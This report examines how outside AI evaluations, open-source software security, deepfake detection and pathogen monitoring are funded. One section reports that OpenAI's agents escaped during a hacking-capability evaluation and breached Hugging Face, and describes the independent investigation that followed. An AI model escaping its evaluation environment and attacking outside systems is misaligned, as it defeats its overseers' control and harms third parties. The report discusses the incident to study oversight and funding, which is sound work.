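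A contract can require the developer to pay the evaluator regardless of the findings, but the evaluator may still worry about getting the next job. Other professions therefore limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. An evaluator that earned equal fees from every client would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%. There are few frontier developers, and not all want outside evaluation, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a looser limit or evaluators that also do other work.

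Developers also control early access to their models, which evaluators cannot get elsewhere. They usually grant it for a few weeks at most, and sometimes for only a few days. Tests for frontier models that an evaluator has spent years building can lose much of their value if a developer stops cooperating. A charity that takes no fees faces this pressure too.

Someone other than the developer being evaluated could pay the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues suggest insurers, large customers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the whole industry. They think even a small levy could greatly expand the field of outside evaluation. But there is little evidence on how well these arrangements work, so they ask for more research and do not choose among them.

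### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped while the company was measuring their hacking ability, and they breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, so the breach tested how evaluators work with a developer when the stakes are high.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on August 26, 2026. They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted records of what the agents had done. Their analysis is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI released its own 37-page report the same day.

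The outside investigators refused a fee from OpenAI but still depended on its resources. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. If all three worked full-time from their first visit on July 29 until publication, that comes to more than $6,000 per person per day worked.

Donors probably paid for the staff time, but the money didn't necessarily come from the funder Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant to Redwood. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, overstates the link by calling it "the grant that bought the investigation". Two of the three investigators were METR employees, and in METR's edition of the report Wijk and colleagues describe Greenblatt as working under contract to METR, which relies on donations.

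The terms gave OpenAI some control over the report. It could remove any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. That scope excluded OpenAI's internal investigation and its plans to prevent another breach. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted, and that they changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented.

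The investigators say they felt pressure because METR needs good relations with developers and they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They stand by their conclusions but say these concerns affected some of their judgement calls. They also praise OpenAI for its openness, which did go further than it had to. But a developer can decline such an investigation, and its willingness to accept the next one may depend on how this one went.

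OpenAI says in its own report that it plans to strengthen the security of its research systems. A developer has an obvious private reason to pay for that. It has less reason to pay for a public account of how its agents behaved, because such an account is useful mainly to other developers, regulators and anyone whose systems the agents might attack.

### Donors as the main payers

METR has accepted no money from AI companies, although it uses a lot of free model access. It has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office and support from the UK's AI Security Institute, but most of its income comes from donations. One donor is Geoff Ralston, whose venture fund invests on the theory that safety companies can support themselves.

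Other groups have the same kinds of backers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, had obtained commitments of that size in 2025, with Coefficient Giving and the charity Schmidt Sciences among its main supporters. Coefficient Giving has also supported Redwood since its early days, when it was called Open Philanthropy and recommended four grants to Redwood worth $9.42 million.

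This money has paid for work that customers would have had trouble buying. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the organisation's first assessment of risks across several developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how staff used them. A customer choosing a chatbot would never see those models, and its security budget would hardly cover inspecting them.

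Donor funding did not remove the pressure to please developers in that project. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good relationships with companies shaped the process, including the decision to offer them a "silent exit option". METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, but did not ask for their approval.

Relying on donations also limits how fast an evaluator can grow. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes explained that fundraising partly limited METR's hiring because AI companies were offering such high pay. She listed free model access and gifts from individual employees of AI companies as sources of conflicting incentives. METR has since stopped accepting gifts from employees of frontier developers.

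That rule may become more important as AI companies make their staff rich. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public as planned, according to Stan. That figure covers all causes, not just AI safety. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

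If some of that money goes to evaluators, their funding will depend on how well the companies they examine do financially, even if no developer pays them directly. A fall in AI share prices could shrink their budgets while developers were also cutting back on safety. METR's rule would exclude gifts from the co-founders while they work at Anthropic, but it would be harder to apply to a foundation that has held the money for years.

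Pooling money from several sources can make researchers less dependent on any one of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a fund for research on making AI systems follow human intent. The fund has reached £27 million and chosen its first 60 grant recipients. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, agencies from several governments and Ralston's venture fund.

Nearly all of this is push funding, although donors could promise to pay for results instead. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start projects on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", a phrase that also fits work without a paying customer.

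### How far customers can push developers towards audits

Developers have commercial reasons to pay for an audit. It might catch a fault before the fault causes an expensive accident, or help win a contract with a hospital or government. Without audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would let careful developers prove they are more careful and charge for it.

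Underwriters Laboratories tests consumer products, and manufacturers pay for its certificate when shoppers avoid uncertified products. American aviation leaders campaigned for the federal safety law of 1926 because they thought air travel could not reach its commercial potential without it. These precedents suggest that an industry will sometimes pay for safety, or even ask for rules, when customers are afraid.

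But Brundage and colleagues doubt that customer demand alone will lead all developers to get outside audits. Some developers do not sell to businesses, and Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to build very advanced AI, has not prioritized selling a product. A developer that does sell may gain more from releasing a model early than from a good audit.

A government can increase demand for audits by requiring them for the AI systems it buys. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, with stricter requirements in health and defence. Such a rule would give auditors paying work without regulating the whole industry, but it would not apply to developers that don't sell to governments.

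A general mandate would reach them. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, which would gain business from such a rule, but the paper acknowledges that a mandate could burden developers without making anyone safer. It also acknowledges that a sudden rush of compulsory work could encourage auditors to produce cheap, shallow reports. It therefore proposes a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for accounting firms after Enron.

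The European Union has taken a partial step with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers that sign it to obtain outside evaluations, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

Even a universal audit mandate would have to specify what auditors should check. Brundage and colleagues found that existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy, with few rules about what it must achieve. A developer could therefore pay for an audit that accurately confirms it followed a weak policy, even though its model was still dangerous.

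## Protecting software that everyone shares

AI developers and their customers all run free software that none of them owns. One example is PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports it, received $683,550 in 2024, according to its *Impact and Transparency Report 2024* (2025). Gartner expected companies to spend $240 billion on information security in 2026, about 350,000 times as much.

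On October 21, 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. Many of those organisations already had security budgets, but hardly any of that money had reached the people who maintain PHP. Two economic models, both more than twenty years old, explain most of this mismatch.

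### How much a firm should spend to protect itself

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) how much a firm should pay to protect one set of information. Let *v* be the chance of a breach if the firm spends nothing extra, *L* the loss from a breach, *z* the amount the firm spends, and *S* the chance of a breach after it has spent *z*. The firm's net gain is then

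(*v* − *S*) × *L* − *z*.

The firm should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of formulas for *S*, both with diminishing returns. In both, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*.

A hypothetical online shop has a 10% chance of a breach that would cost it $10 million, so its expected loss is $1 million. If *S* = *v*/(1 + *z*/$40,000), a function from the first family, the first $40,000 of spending halves the risk. The shop does best by spending $160,000, which cuts the chance of a breach to 2%. That is 16% of the expected loss, well under the limit.

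The 37% limit depends on how quickly spending reduces risk. In 2006, Jan Willemson constructed a case that also has diminishing returns, but in which the firm should spend half of its expected loss. Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the limit holds for a broad class of formulas relating spending to risk.

The model's most important omission here is that *L* counts only the firm's own loss. Suppose the breach would also cost the shop's customers $30 million. The best amount to spend for the shop and its customers combined would then be $360,000, which would cut the risk to 1%. That is $200,000 more than the shop would choose to spend, and it would save another $400,000 in expected losses, but only $100,000 of that saving would go to the shop. Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues added such outside losses to the model in 2015 and found that they raise the best level of spending by at most 37%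 of the expected outside loss.

The firm in this model also protects only itself, whereas a repair to PHP protects every website that installs it. Suppose flaws in PHP cost each of 100,000 small shops $500 a year, and an audit costing $300,000 would halve that. The audit would save the shops $25 million a year together, but only $250 each, so no shop would commission it. The same shop might pay $100 a year for a filter that blocked half the attacks on its own site. A security company can build a business on the filter because it can withhold it from shops that don't pay.

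### Total effort, the weakest member and the best effort

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) compares three ways a group's security can depend on its members. In each, members choose how much work to do by weighing their own gain against their own cost.

| What security depends on | Example | What happens if each member acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Many people search the same code for flaws | The member that gains most relative to its cost does the work, and the others free-ride |
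| The weakest member | Several offices share a network, and an attacker needs to enter only one | Everyone does only as much as the member that gains least relative to its cost |
| The best effort | One good repair protects everyone who copies it | The member that gains most relative to its cost does the work, and the others free-ride |

When a group's security depends on its weakest member, nobody can free-ride, because a member that does less than the rest lowers everyone's protection, including its own. Members also gain nothing by doing more than the weakest one. Outside money should therefore go to the weakest member, or a rule should require a minimum from everyone. Larger groups are at greater risk because each new member may be weaker than all the others.

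In the other two cases, the group depends on one member with an unusually large stake. Suppose an audit costs $300,000 and ten hosting companies would benefit. If the biggest company would save $400,000, it pays for the audit and the rest benefit for free. If the biggest would save $200,000 and the others $50,000 each, the group would save $650,000 but no company would pay for the audit. Varian finds that the group does best when whoever can do the work most cheaply does it, taking everyone's gains into account. For PHP, those people are the few developers who understand the core of the language, but they don't gain the most from their work.

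PHP's donations partly fit this picture. Open Collective's *PHP Foundation* shows that the foundation collected about $2.9 million through its public donations page between late 2021 and April 2026. About a third came from two companies, Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, and JetBrains, which sells programming tools. GoDaddy, a large web host, gave $48,000. But more than 1,800 people and organisations contributed, so free-riding is less complete than in Varian's simple version.

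The PHP Foundation tries to attract more sponsorship by offering benefits that only sponsors receive. It says a company can get its logo on the website, mentions on social media and a seat on the advisory board for between $12,000 and $100,000 a year. Those benefits may be worth buying for a firm that sells to PHP developers, but they're worth very little to a bank or government department that just runs its website on PHP.

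### The PHP emergency

In the more serious of the two flaws, a request that hit the memory limit at the wrong moment could cause PHP to leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could exploit this to take control of the server.

PHP's developers had seen signs of this in 2024, when Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds open-source software, paid for an audit by the security firm Quarkslab. The two-month audit found 17 problems that affected security, but the budget covered only the most critical code, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While fixing one of the problems, a developer contracted by the foundation noticed the memory flaw. Nobody found a practical way to exploit it, and the team had clearer dangers to deal with.

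The team then struggled to choose a repair. According to Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026), one option would have broken existing programs, another would have given attackers a new way to overload servers, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of add-ons. The developers made decisions by consensus and feared releasing the wrong fix, so work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) blames the delay on both the team's decision-making and its lack of resources. More money might have freed developers to work on the problem, but they would still have had to agree on which drawback to accept. The team has since begun moving to majority decisions.

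AI helped end the delay. On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source projects. On August 11 it reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. From then on, the repair was the top priority for the foundation's security staff, who eventually worked around the clock and through weekends. OpenAI and the cloud security company Wiz later found more ways to exploit the flaw.

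The organisations involved kept the flaws secret until the reference numbers began to circulate online on October 20, two days before the planned release. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack working. The foundation brought the release forward by only a day because the distributors who package PHP for users were not ready.

Different people paid for each stage:

| Stage | Who did the work | Who bore the cost |
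|---|---|---|
| First audit, 2024 | Quarkslab | The Sovereign Tech Agency |
| Finding a working attack, 2026 | Calif, OpenAI and Wiz | Mainly AI and security companies |
| Writing and checking the repair | PHP's security team and the foundation's contractors | Donors, grantmakers and volunteers |
| Installing the repair | Hosting companies and website operators | The same companies and operators |

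Everyone who runs PHP benefited, as did the people who use their websites, whether or not they had given the foundation any money. The foundation has one full-time employee, its director Elizabeth Barron, and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Barron told Reuters that PHP was "incredibly underfunded" (*PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says*, 2026). The foundation's accounts support her claim, though she has an obvious interest in making it.

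It is hard to say how much damage the repair prevented. Organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation limited access to their sites, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the security world overreacted. Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, before the announcement, according to a statement quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). The security company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts afterwards. But Barron told Reuters that she knew of no successful attack before the announcement or on a repaired site, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no wave of break-ins.

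Few break-ins could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that operators installed the fix in time. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, says that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacks. This seems the better reading, because working attacks existed. But the ambiguity makes fundraising harder, because a company that suffered no loss can easily conclude that it had nothing to pay for.

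### Who has paid for shared defence so far

AI companies have recently made the largest contributions. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability. The project's partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of the donations went to two security programmes, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

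Companies can use credits to search their own code or a free library for flaws, but maintainers can't use them as income. The cash available to help maintainers respond to those flaws had to come from donations, and it was at most 4% of the value of the credits.

OpenAI launched Patch the Planet two months later with more emphasis on repairs. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check every flaw before they report it, then help write and test a repair. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says that participating projects also receive AI subscriptions and credits for their own development work. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the engineers proposed 64 changes across 19 projects in the first week, and that maintainers had accepted 37 by the time it was published.

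Both AI companies get publicity and experience from this work, and both also sell cyber-defence. They may also want to show that their models help defenders as well as attackers. These are good enough reasons to start a programme, but a company can end it when its priorities change.

Anthropic has also paid for a more ambitious kind of protection. Its *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a joint project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first fixed bugs it had found. A computer can check each proof, so users don't need to trust the model that wrote it. By comparison, experts had needed 20 person-years to verify one operating system kernel, seL4.

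A proof rules out a whole class of flaw, but only under its stated conditions. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of fault. Someone must also choose which properties are worth proving and update the proof when the code changes.

Governments have used prizes as well as grants. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. It offered $29.5 million in prizes, including $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the top three teams in the final. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source code so they could count how many each system found. In the final, the seven competing systems together found 54 of the planted flaws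 (86%) and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

The prizes worked as a pull mechanism for tools. The finalists had to release their systems as open source so that anyone could use them. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, later put its engineers to work on Patch the Planet. DARPA then offered another $1.4 million for getting the technology into important real-world software, evidently because it did not expect a working tool to spread on its own.

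Most of the money for maintainers is still push funding. The Sovereign Tech Agency has given the PHP Foundation about $214,000 through its donations page. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security, to be managed by Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. Part of that paid for a new team at PHP to handle security across the language's wider ecosystem, as the PHP Foundation (2026) announced in May. Public statements of support have been easier to obtain than funding. For example, a 2026 open letter on AI cyber-defence contained no financial commitments.

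### Whether cheap discovery removes the need for outside money

If an AI model can find and repair a flaw for a few hundred dollars, free software may no longer need donors. A volunteer could afford the work, or one of the thousands of companies that use the software could do it as a favour. By Varian's reasoning, lower costs make it more likely that one person or company will benefit enough from a repair to pay for it alone.

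Searching for software flaws has become far cheaper. Trail of Bits used OpenAI's model to look for flaws in a heavily reviewed code library, and in less than a day the model built a testing system that the firm thinks would have taken an expert two to three weeks. One maintainer told Trail of Bits that the programme found nine new flaws in four days, although the project had been audited the year before. Trail of Bits concludes that the expensive part of security is now everything after discovery, including confirming that a flaw is real and writing a fix that maintainers will accept.

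Cheaper searching can even increase the total cost of finding and fixing flaws. Suppose each flaw in a project costs $20,000 to find and $10,000 to confirm, repair and release, and outsiders find ten a year. They spend $200,000 on searching, and the maintainers spend $100,000 on fixes. If finding a flaw then costs only $200 and outsiders find 100 a year, they spend $20,000, but the maintainers' costs rise to $1 million. Even if AI also halves the maintainers' cost per flaw, they still spend $500,000, five times what they spent before.

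Project Glasswing shows signs of this pattern. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, according to a dashboard quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 repairs among roughly 26,000 findings. Only about one in ten findings had reached a maintainer, and about 8% of those were known to be fixed. VulnCheck attributes the delay to the human work of checking, coordinating and repairing.

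The figures are an imperfect measure of that work. Many findings may turn out to be false, and some repairs were probably still under way, because Anthropic normally follows the convention of allowing 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of repairs suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details outsiders would need to explain it.

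PHP's own records show that between July 1 and mid-October its security team disclosed 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI tools help sort the reports, but a person makes each decision. Barron told Reuters that PHP also receives nearly twice as many proposed code changes as it did a year ago, while the number of contributors hasn't doubled.

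Some repairs now take very little effort. The maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, wrote and accepted eight fixes within hours of receiving private reports from Trail of Bits. Those maintainers were available, and each fault seems to have had a fairly contained solution. PHP's memory flaw was harder to fix because every candidate repair would have hurt somebody. AI produced a working attack, which ended the argument about whether the problem was urgent, but the developers still had to choose which harm to accept.

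Installing a repair takes more work, and neither AI companies nor donors usually fund the people who do it. A website operator has to test the new version and may have to rewrite old code. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that many services run versions of PHP that no longer receive support. The installation problem resembles Varian's weakest-member case when a neglected website shares a server or a password with others. Attackers can use similar models to turn a published repair into an attack, so operators have less time to install it than they used to.

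Cheap AI therefore reduces the need to pay people to search for flaws, but it does not remove the need to pay maintainers. A prize or bounty would suit some of their work, such as a repair that passes an agreed set of tests, but would suit other parts badly. A maintainer who spends a week rejecting false reports saves everyone time but produces nothing that a funder could count, and paying for each repair would encourage people to send in trivial ones. A salary suits this work better, provided that it lasts. The grant for PHP's new security team was for six months, according to the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), and in June the foundation was already looking for ways to keep the team going afterwards.

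## Detecting fakes and detecting outbreaks

A detector protects people only if someone acts on its warning, so what a buyer will pay for one depends on what the buyer can do with the warning and how much of the benefit the buyer keeps. A bank that learns a caller's voice is fake can refuse the transfer and keep the money. When a health agency finds a new virus in sewage, its warning can help the whole country, including people who paid nothing for the test.

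AI has increased the need for both kinds of detection. It has made voices and faces easy to fake, and it may help someone build a dangerous pathogen.

### Fake voices, images and video

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the company's finance chief and several colleagues. They were all fakes, and the employee sent the criminals about $25 million.

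Most detectors are AI models trained on real and generated recordings. A cloned voice may lack the small irregularities of human speech, and the lips in a generated video may not quite match the sound. The detector turns such traces into a score, and the buyer decides how high the score must be to raise an alarm.

A bank can profit from a detector that is usually wrong when it raises an alarm. Suppose its call centre takes a million calls a year, and 1,000 of them use a cloned voice. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real callers will raise about 10,900 alarms, of which only 900 are correct. Asking each flagged caller for a second proof of identity costs the bank $3, or about $33,000 in total. If each fake call would have led to a $1,000 theft on average, the detector saves $900,000.

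A newspaper with the same detector is in a worse position because it has no reliable second check on an anonymous video of a politician. Asking the politician doesn't settle it, since a guilty one would deny a real video too. If the newspaper labelled 1% of real videos as fake, it would mislead its readers and soon lose their trust.

Detectors also do much worse on fakes unlike those in their training data. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on material in 52 languages that circulated online in 2024. It scored them on how reliably they rated a fake as more suspicious than a real item, with 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for guessing. Compared with older tests, the scores of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, which left them close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better but did not match trained human analysts.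 Generators and detectors have both changed since then, so the results suggest that detectors may struggle with new fakes, but they don't measure how well the products on sale in 2026 work.

The main customers for tools that detect fakes are banks, insurers, call centres and companies that check identities online. Pindrop, which screens phone calls, borrowed $100 million from the lender Hercules Capital in July 2024. Lenders care more about repayment than rapid growth, so a loan of that size suggests Pindrop had steady sales. Reality Defender, which checks voices, images and video, announced in October 2024 that it had expanded its Series A round to $33 million.

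Elections have no buyer like the bank. Each voter gains a little when someone exposes a fake, but hardly any would pay for a subscription. A campaign wants to expose only the fakes that hurt its own candidate. A social network could check everything its users post, but it loses little money when a fake misleads them.

Voters get some protection from companies that sell to banks. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Pindrop, one of these companies, analysed the recording and identified the software that had probably produced it. The publicity was useful to Pindrop, but publicity gives a company little reason to check every suspicious recording in every local election.

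Donors have also paid for free detection tools. TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, offered them to journalists and election officials in 2024. It closed in January 2025, two months after the US presidential election, and released its technology as open source. Some of the material in Chandra and colleagues' test came from its users, so this donor-funded work can still help companies improve the detectors they sell.

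### What outbreak monitors look for

People infected with certain viruses shed them in their faeces, often before they feel ill. One sample from a sewage treatment plant can therefore cover thousands of people, including those who never see a doctor. Laboratories use a PCR test to measure the amount of a known virus, and genetic sequencing to read the virus's code, which can reveal a new variant.

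The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also looks for pathogens at airports. *Leveraging a Strategic Public–Private Partnership to Launch an Airport-Based Pathogen Monitoring Program* (Friedman, Morfino and Ernst, 2025) describes its programme with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and an airport spa company that had switched to COVID-19 testing. Arriving travellers volunteer nasal samples, and staff also collect air samples and wastewater from aircraft. PCR results take 24 to 48 hours and sequencing takes up to ten days. By August 2024 the programme had tested more than 600,000 travellers and 1,200 wastewater samples across ten airports.

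The programme helps health officials study new variants and adjust their precautions, but it does not try to trace infected passengers. When a new variant appears, it can add staff and tests within hours. In November 2021, just as scientists identified the Omicron variant, it grew within days from a pilot into a system covering several airports.

Friedman and colleagues work for the CDC and its two commercial partners, so they have an interest in presenting the partnership as a success. But they give specific reasons why the CDC needed companies: to get security clearance for staff, recruit travellers without delaying them, and design a device to collect wastewater from a plane.

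A company could sell the results only to subscribers. A hospital chain might pay for early warning so it could order supplies before its competitors. But most of the benefit comes from public action, and officials can't warn a city without also warning the people who didn't subscribe. Even if only subscribers heard the warning, anyone they avoided infecting would benefit without paying.

The organisation best placed to collect a sample may not want the result. An airline that tested samples from its planes could frighten passengers away, while most of the benefit would go to the country where the planes landed.

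### Ginkgo's revenue during and after the pandemic

Ginkgo entered this business during COVID-19 with tests for schools. Laboratories tested samples from many pupils together, which made regular checks affordable. In the *DNA Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, Ginkgo Bioworks' chief executive, Jason Kelly, said the company had helped 5,000 schools open. A school could send two or three infected children home instead of closing.

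Ginkgo Bioworks (2022) reported that it was testing more than 280,000 people a week, and its biosecurity revenue for 2021 was more than eleven times the 2020 figure. Pooled school testing was the main cause of that growth, as the company told investors at the time. The table shows biosecurity revenue from the company's annual results and the forecasts it published early in each year.

| Year | Biosecurity revenue | Revenue minus direct costs | Forecast early that year |
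|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $17m | $2m | – |
| 2021 | $201m | $71m | – |
| 2022 | $334m | $130m | At least $160m |
| 2023 | $108m | $54m | At least $100m |
| 2024 | $53m | $15m | At least $50m |
| 2025 | $37m | $6m | At least $50m |

Revenue fell by 89% in the three years after the peak. Gross profit fell even faster, although Ginkgo also reports a profit margin for 2025 that implies a gross profit closer to $9 million that year. The biosecurity business as a whole made an operating loss in 2025.

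### How much of the fall the end of testing explains

The simplest explanation is that schools no longer needed COVID-19 tests. Ginkgo Bioworks (2023) gave this reason for the initial fall in sales in late 2022, and Ginkgo Bioworks (2024) did so for the much larger drop in 2023. It probably accounts for most of the fall from the peak.

That part of the fall is not evidence of a market failure, because schools stopped buying when the need passed. A school gained directly from staying open, so its position was closer to the bank's than to the voter's.

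The end of school testing does less to explain the weak revenue of the business that remained. In early 2023, Ginkgo expected nearly half of that year's revenue, or almost $50 million, to come from newer and steadier work such as monitoring pathogens for governments. In 2025, the whole biosecurity business brought in only $37 million. Its fourth-quarter revenue was $8 million in 2023, $9 million in 2024 and $7 million in 2025, so monitoring did not grow to replace the tests.

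By early 2024, Ginkgo had pilots, programmes or memoranda of understanding in 14 countries, though the memoranda were not sales. Ginkgo Bioworks (2025) forecast revenue of at least $50 million for the coming year, assuming government funding would remain available. Actual revenue was about a quarter lower. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) did not give a cause for the shortfall, but it listed government budgets and weak demand for monitoring among the risks to its business.

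Ginkgo's accounts alone can't prove that governments spend too little on early warning, since the company may have charged too much or lost work to competitors. But the need for early warning did not end with school testing. Monitoring is most useful before anyone knows an outbreak has begun, so it has to continue through quiet years, when a government has little to show for the money. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), calls for monitoring systems built for "continuous readiness".

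### One buyer for a national wastewater programme

Biobot Analytics, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, grew with the help of federal contracts. In May 2021, the US health department gave it a twelve-week contract to test sewage from 320 treatment plants serving 100 million people, according to WaterWorld's *HHS to establish wastewater-based disease monitoring program* (2021).

In April 2022, the CDC chose Biobot to test samples for its National Wastewater Surveillance System and to recruit more sites, according to Biobot Analytics' *A Review of Biobot’s Successful Partnership with the CDC*. Biobot added tests for mpox that September. By February 2023, when it announced a contract extension of only six months, Biobot was supplying data from more than 400 sites that served 60 million people, according to Biobot Analytics' *U.S. Centers for Disease Control to extend National Wastewater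 Surveillance System contract* (2023).

That coverage was possible because a single public customer, the CDC, could pay for all the sites at once, include places that would never have bought the service, and share the findings with everyone. If each town had to buy its own tests, many would leave it to their neighbours to pay, and the rest might use different methods, making their results hard to compare.

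The same arrangement left Biobot exposed to one purchasing decision. On September 26, 2023, the CDC awarded the work to Verily, a health technology company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The contract was worth $38 million over up to five years, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2023). In a response quoted there, Biobot said it was disappointed and that the decision "had nothing to do with our past performance". Verily (2023) announced its selection on October 2.

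Biobot protested to the Government Accountability Office, which reviews disputes over federal contracts. Dark Daily, a trade publication for medical laboratories, reported that the dispute might be delaying surveillance. The World Socialist Web Site, a persistent critic of US pandemic policy, complained that the change had cut off one of the few reliable sources of information about COVID-19.

The CDC was still buying, but from a different supplier. If it spends the full $38 million over five years, it will pay Verily $7.6 million a year, or about 13 cents per person if Verily covers as many people as Biobot did. Taxpayers benefit when companies compete for the contract, and the public is still warned of outbreaks if the new supplier does the job well.

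For an investor in Biobot, however, the effect was much the same as if the buyer had disappeared. Few other customers want a national map of viruses in sewage, so Biobot could not easily sell the same service elsewhere. Makers of biodefence drugs and vaccines also depend on one government buyer, under the US programme Project BioShield.

Short contracts make this problem worse. A company with only twelve weeks or six months of work has little reason to build a laboratory that takes years to pay for itself. Verily's contract, which could run until September 2028, is a better basis for investment, but its term is "up to" five years, so the full five are not guaranteed.

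Spare capacity adds to the cost. Friedman and colleagues see an advantage in the airport programme's ability to expand within hours and shrink again when an emergency ends. That is useful to the CDC, but someone has to pay for staff and equipment between emergencies. If the contract pays only for tests, the supplier bears that cost.

### New owners for Ginkgo's business

On April 3, 2026, Ginkgo transferred its biosecurity business to a new private company, Perimeter Systems, in return for about 20% of Perimeter's shares, according to Ginkgo Bioworks' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Kelly told investors that Ginkgo wanted to spend its own cash on automated laboratories, and that investors in defence technology had approached the company about biosecurity.

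Perimeter Systems (2026) announced $60 million in funding when it launched that month, more than one and a half times what the business had earned in 2025. Its backers include Ralston's Safe AI Fund, according to Crowell & Moring (2026), the law firm that advised the lead investor. The backers are betting on future demand, since sales alone would not justify much optimism. Kelly expects the new company to become a major biodefence contractor serving "the government and others". Better access to defence budgets could bring in more money, but Perimeter would still depend on what governments decide to buy.

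Perimeter is also looking for private customers. In August 2026, it began offering hospitals a service that monitors infections (Perimeter Systems, *Perimeter and Culturewell® Launch Joint Offering to Prevent Healthcare-Associated Infections*, 2026). A hospital has its own reasons to pay for a warning, because it may have to close beds and treat patients for longer when they catch infections on its wards. It has much less reason to pay for tests on planes landing at the nearest airport.

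## Project BioShield: a guaranteed market for biodefence drugs and vaccines

Since 2004 the United States government has tried to make itself a customer that biodefence companies can rely on. Through its main programme, Project BioShield, it signs contracts to buy drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks while the products are still in development. Under this arrangement, called guaranteed procurement, the buyer agrees to take a set quantity from a named supplier once the product meets set requirements.

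The programme grew out of the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, when letters containing spores made 22 people ill, five of whom died. The government wanted a better anthrax vaccine and defences against smallpox, botulism and radiation, but few companies wanted to make them.

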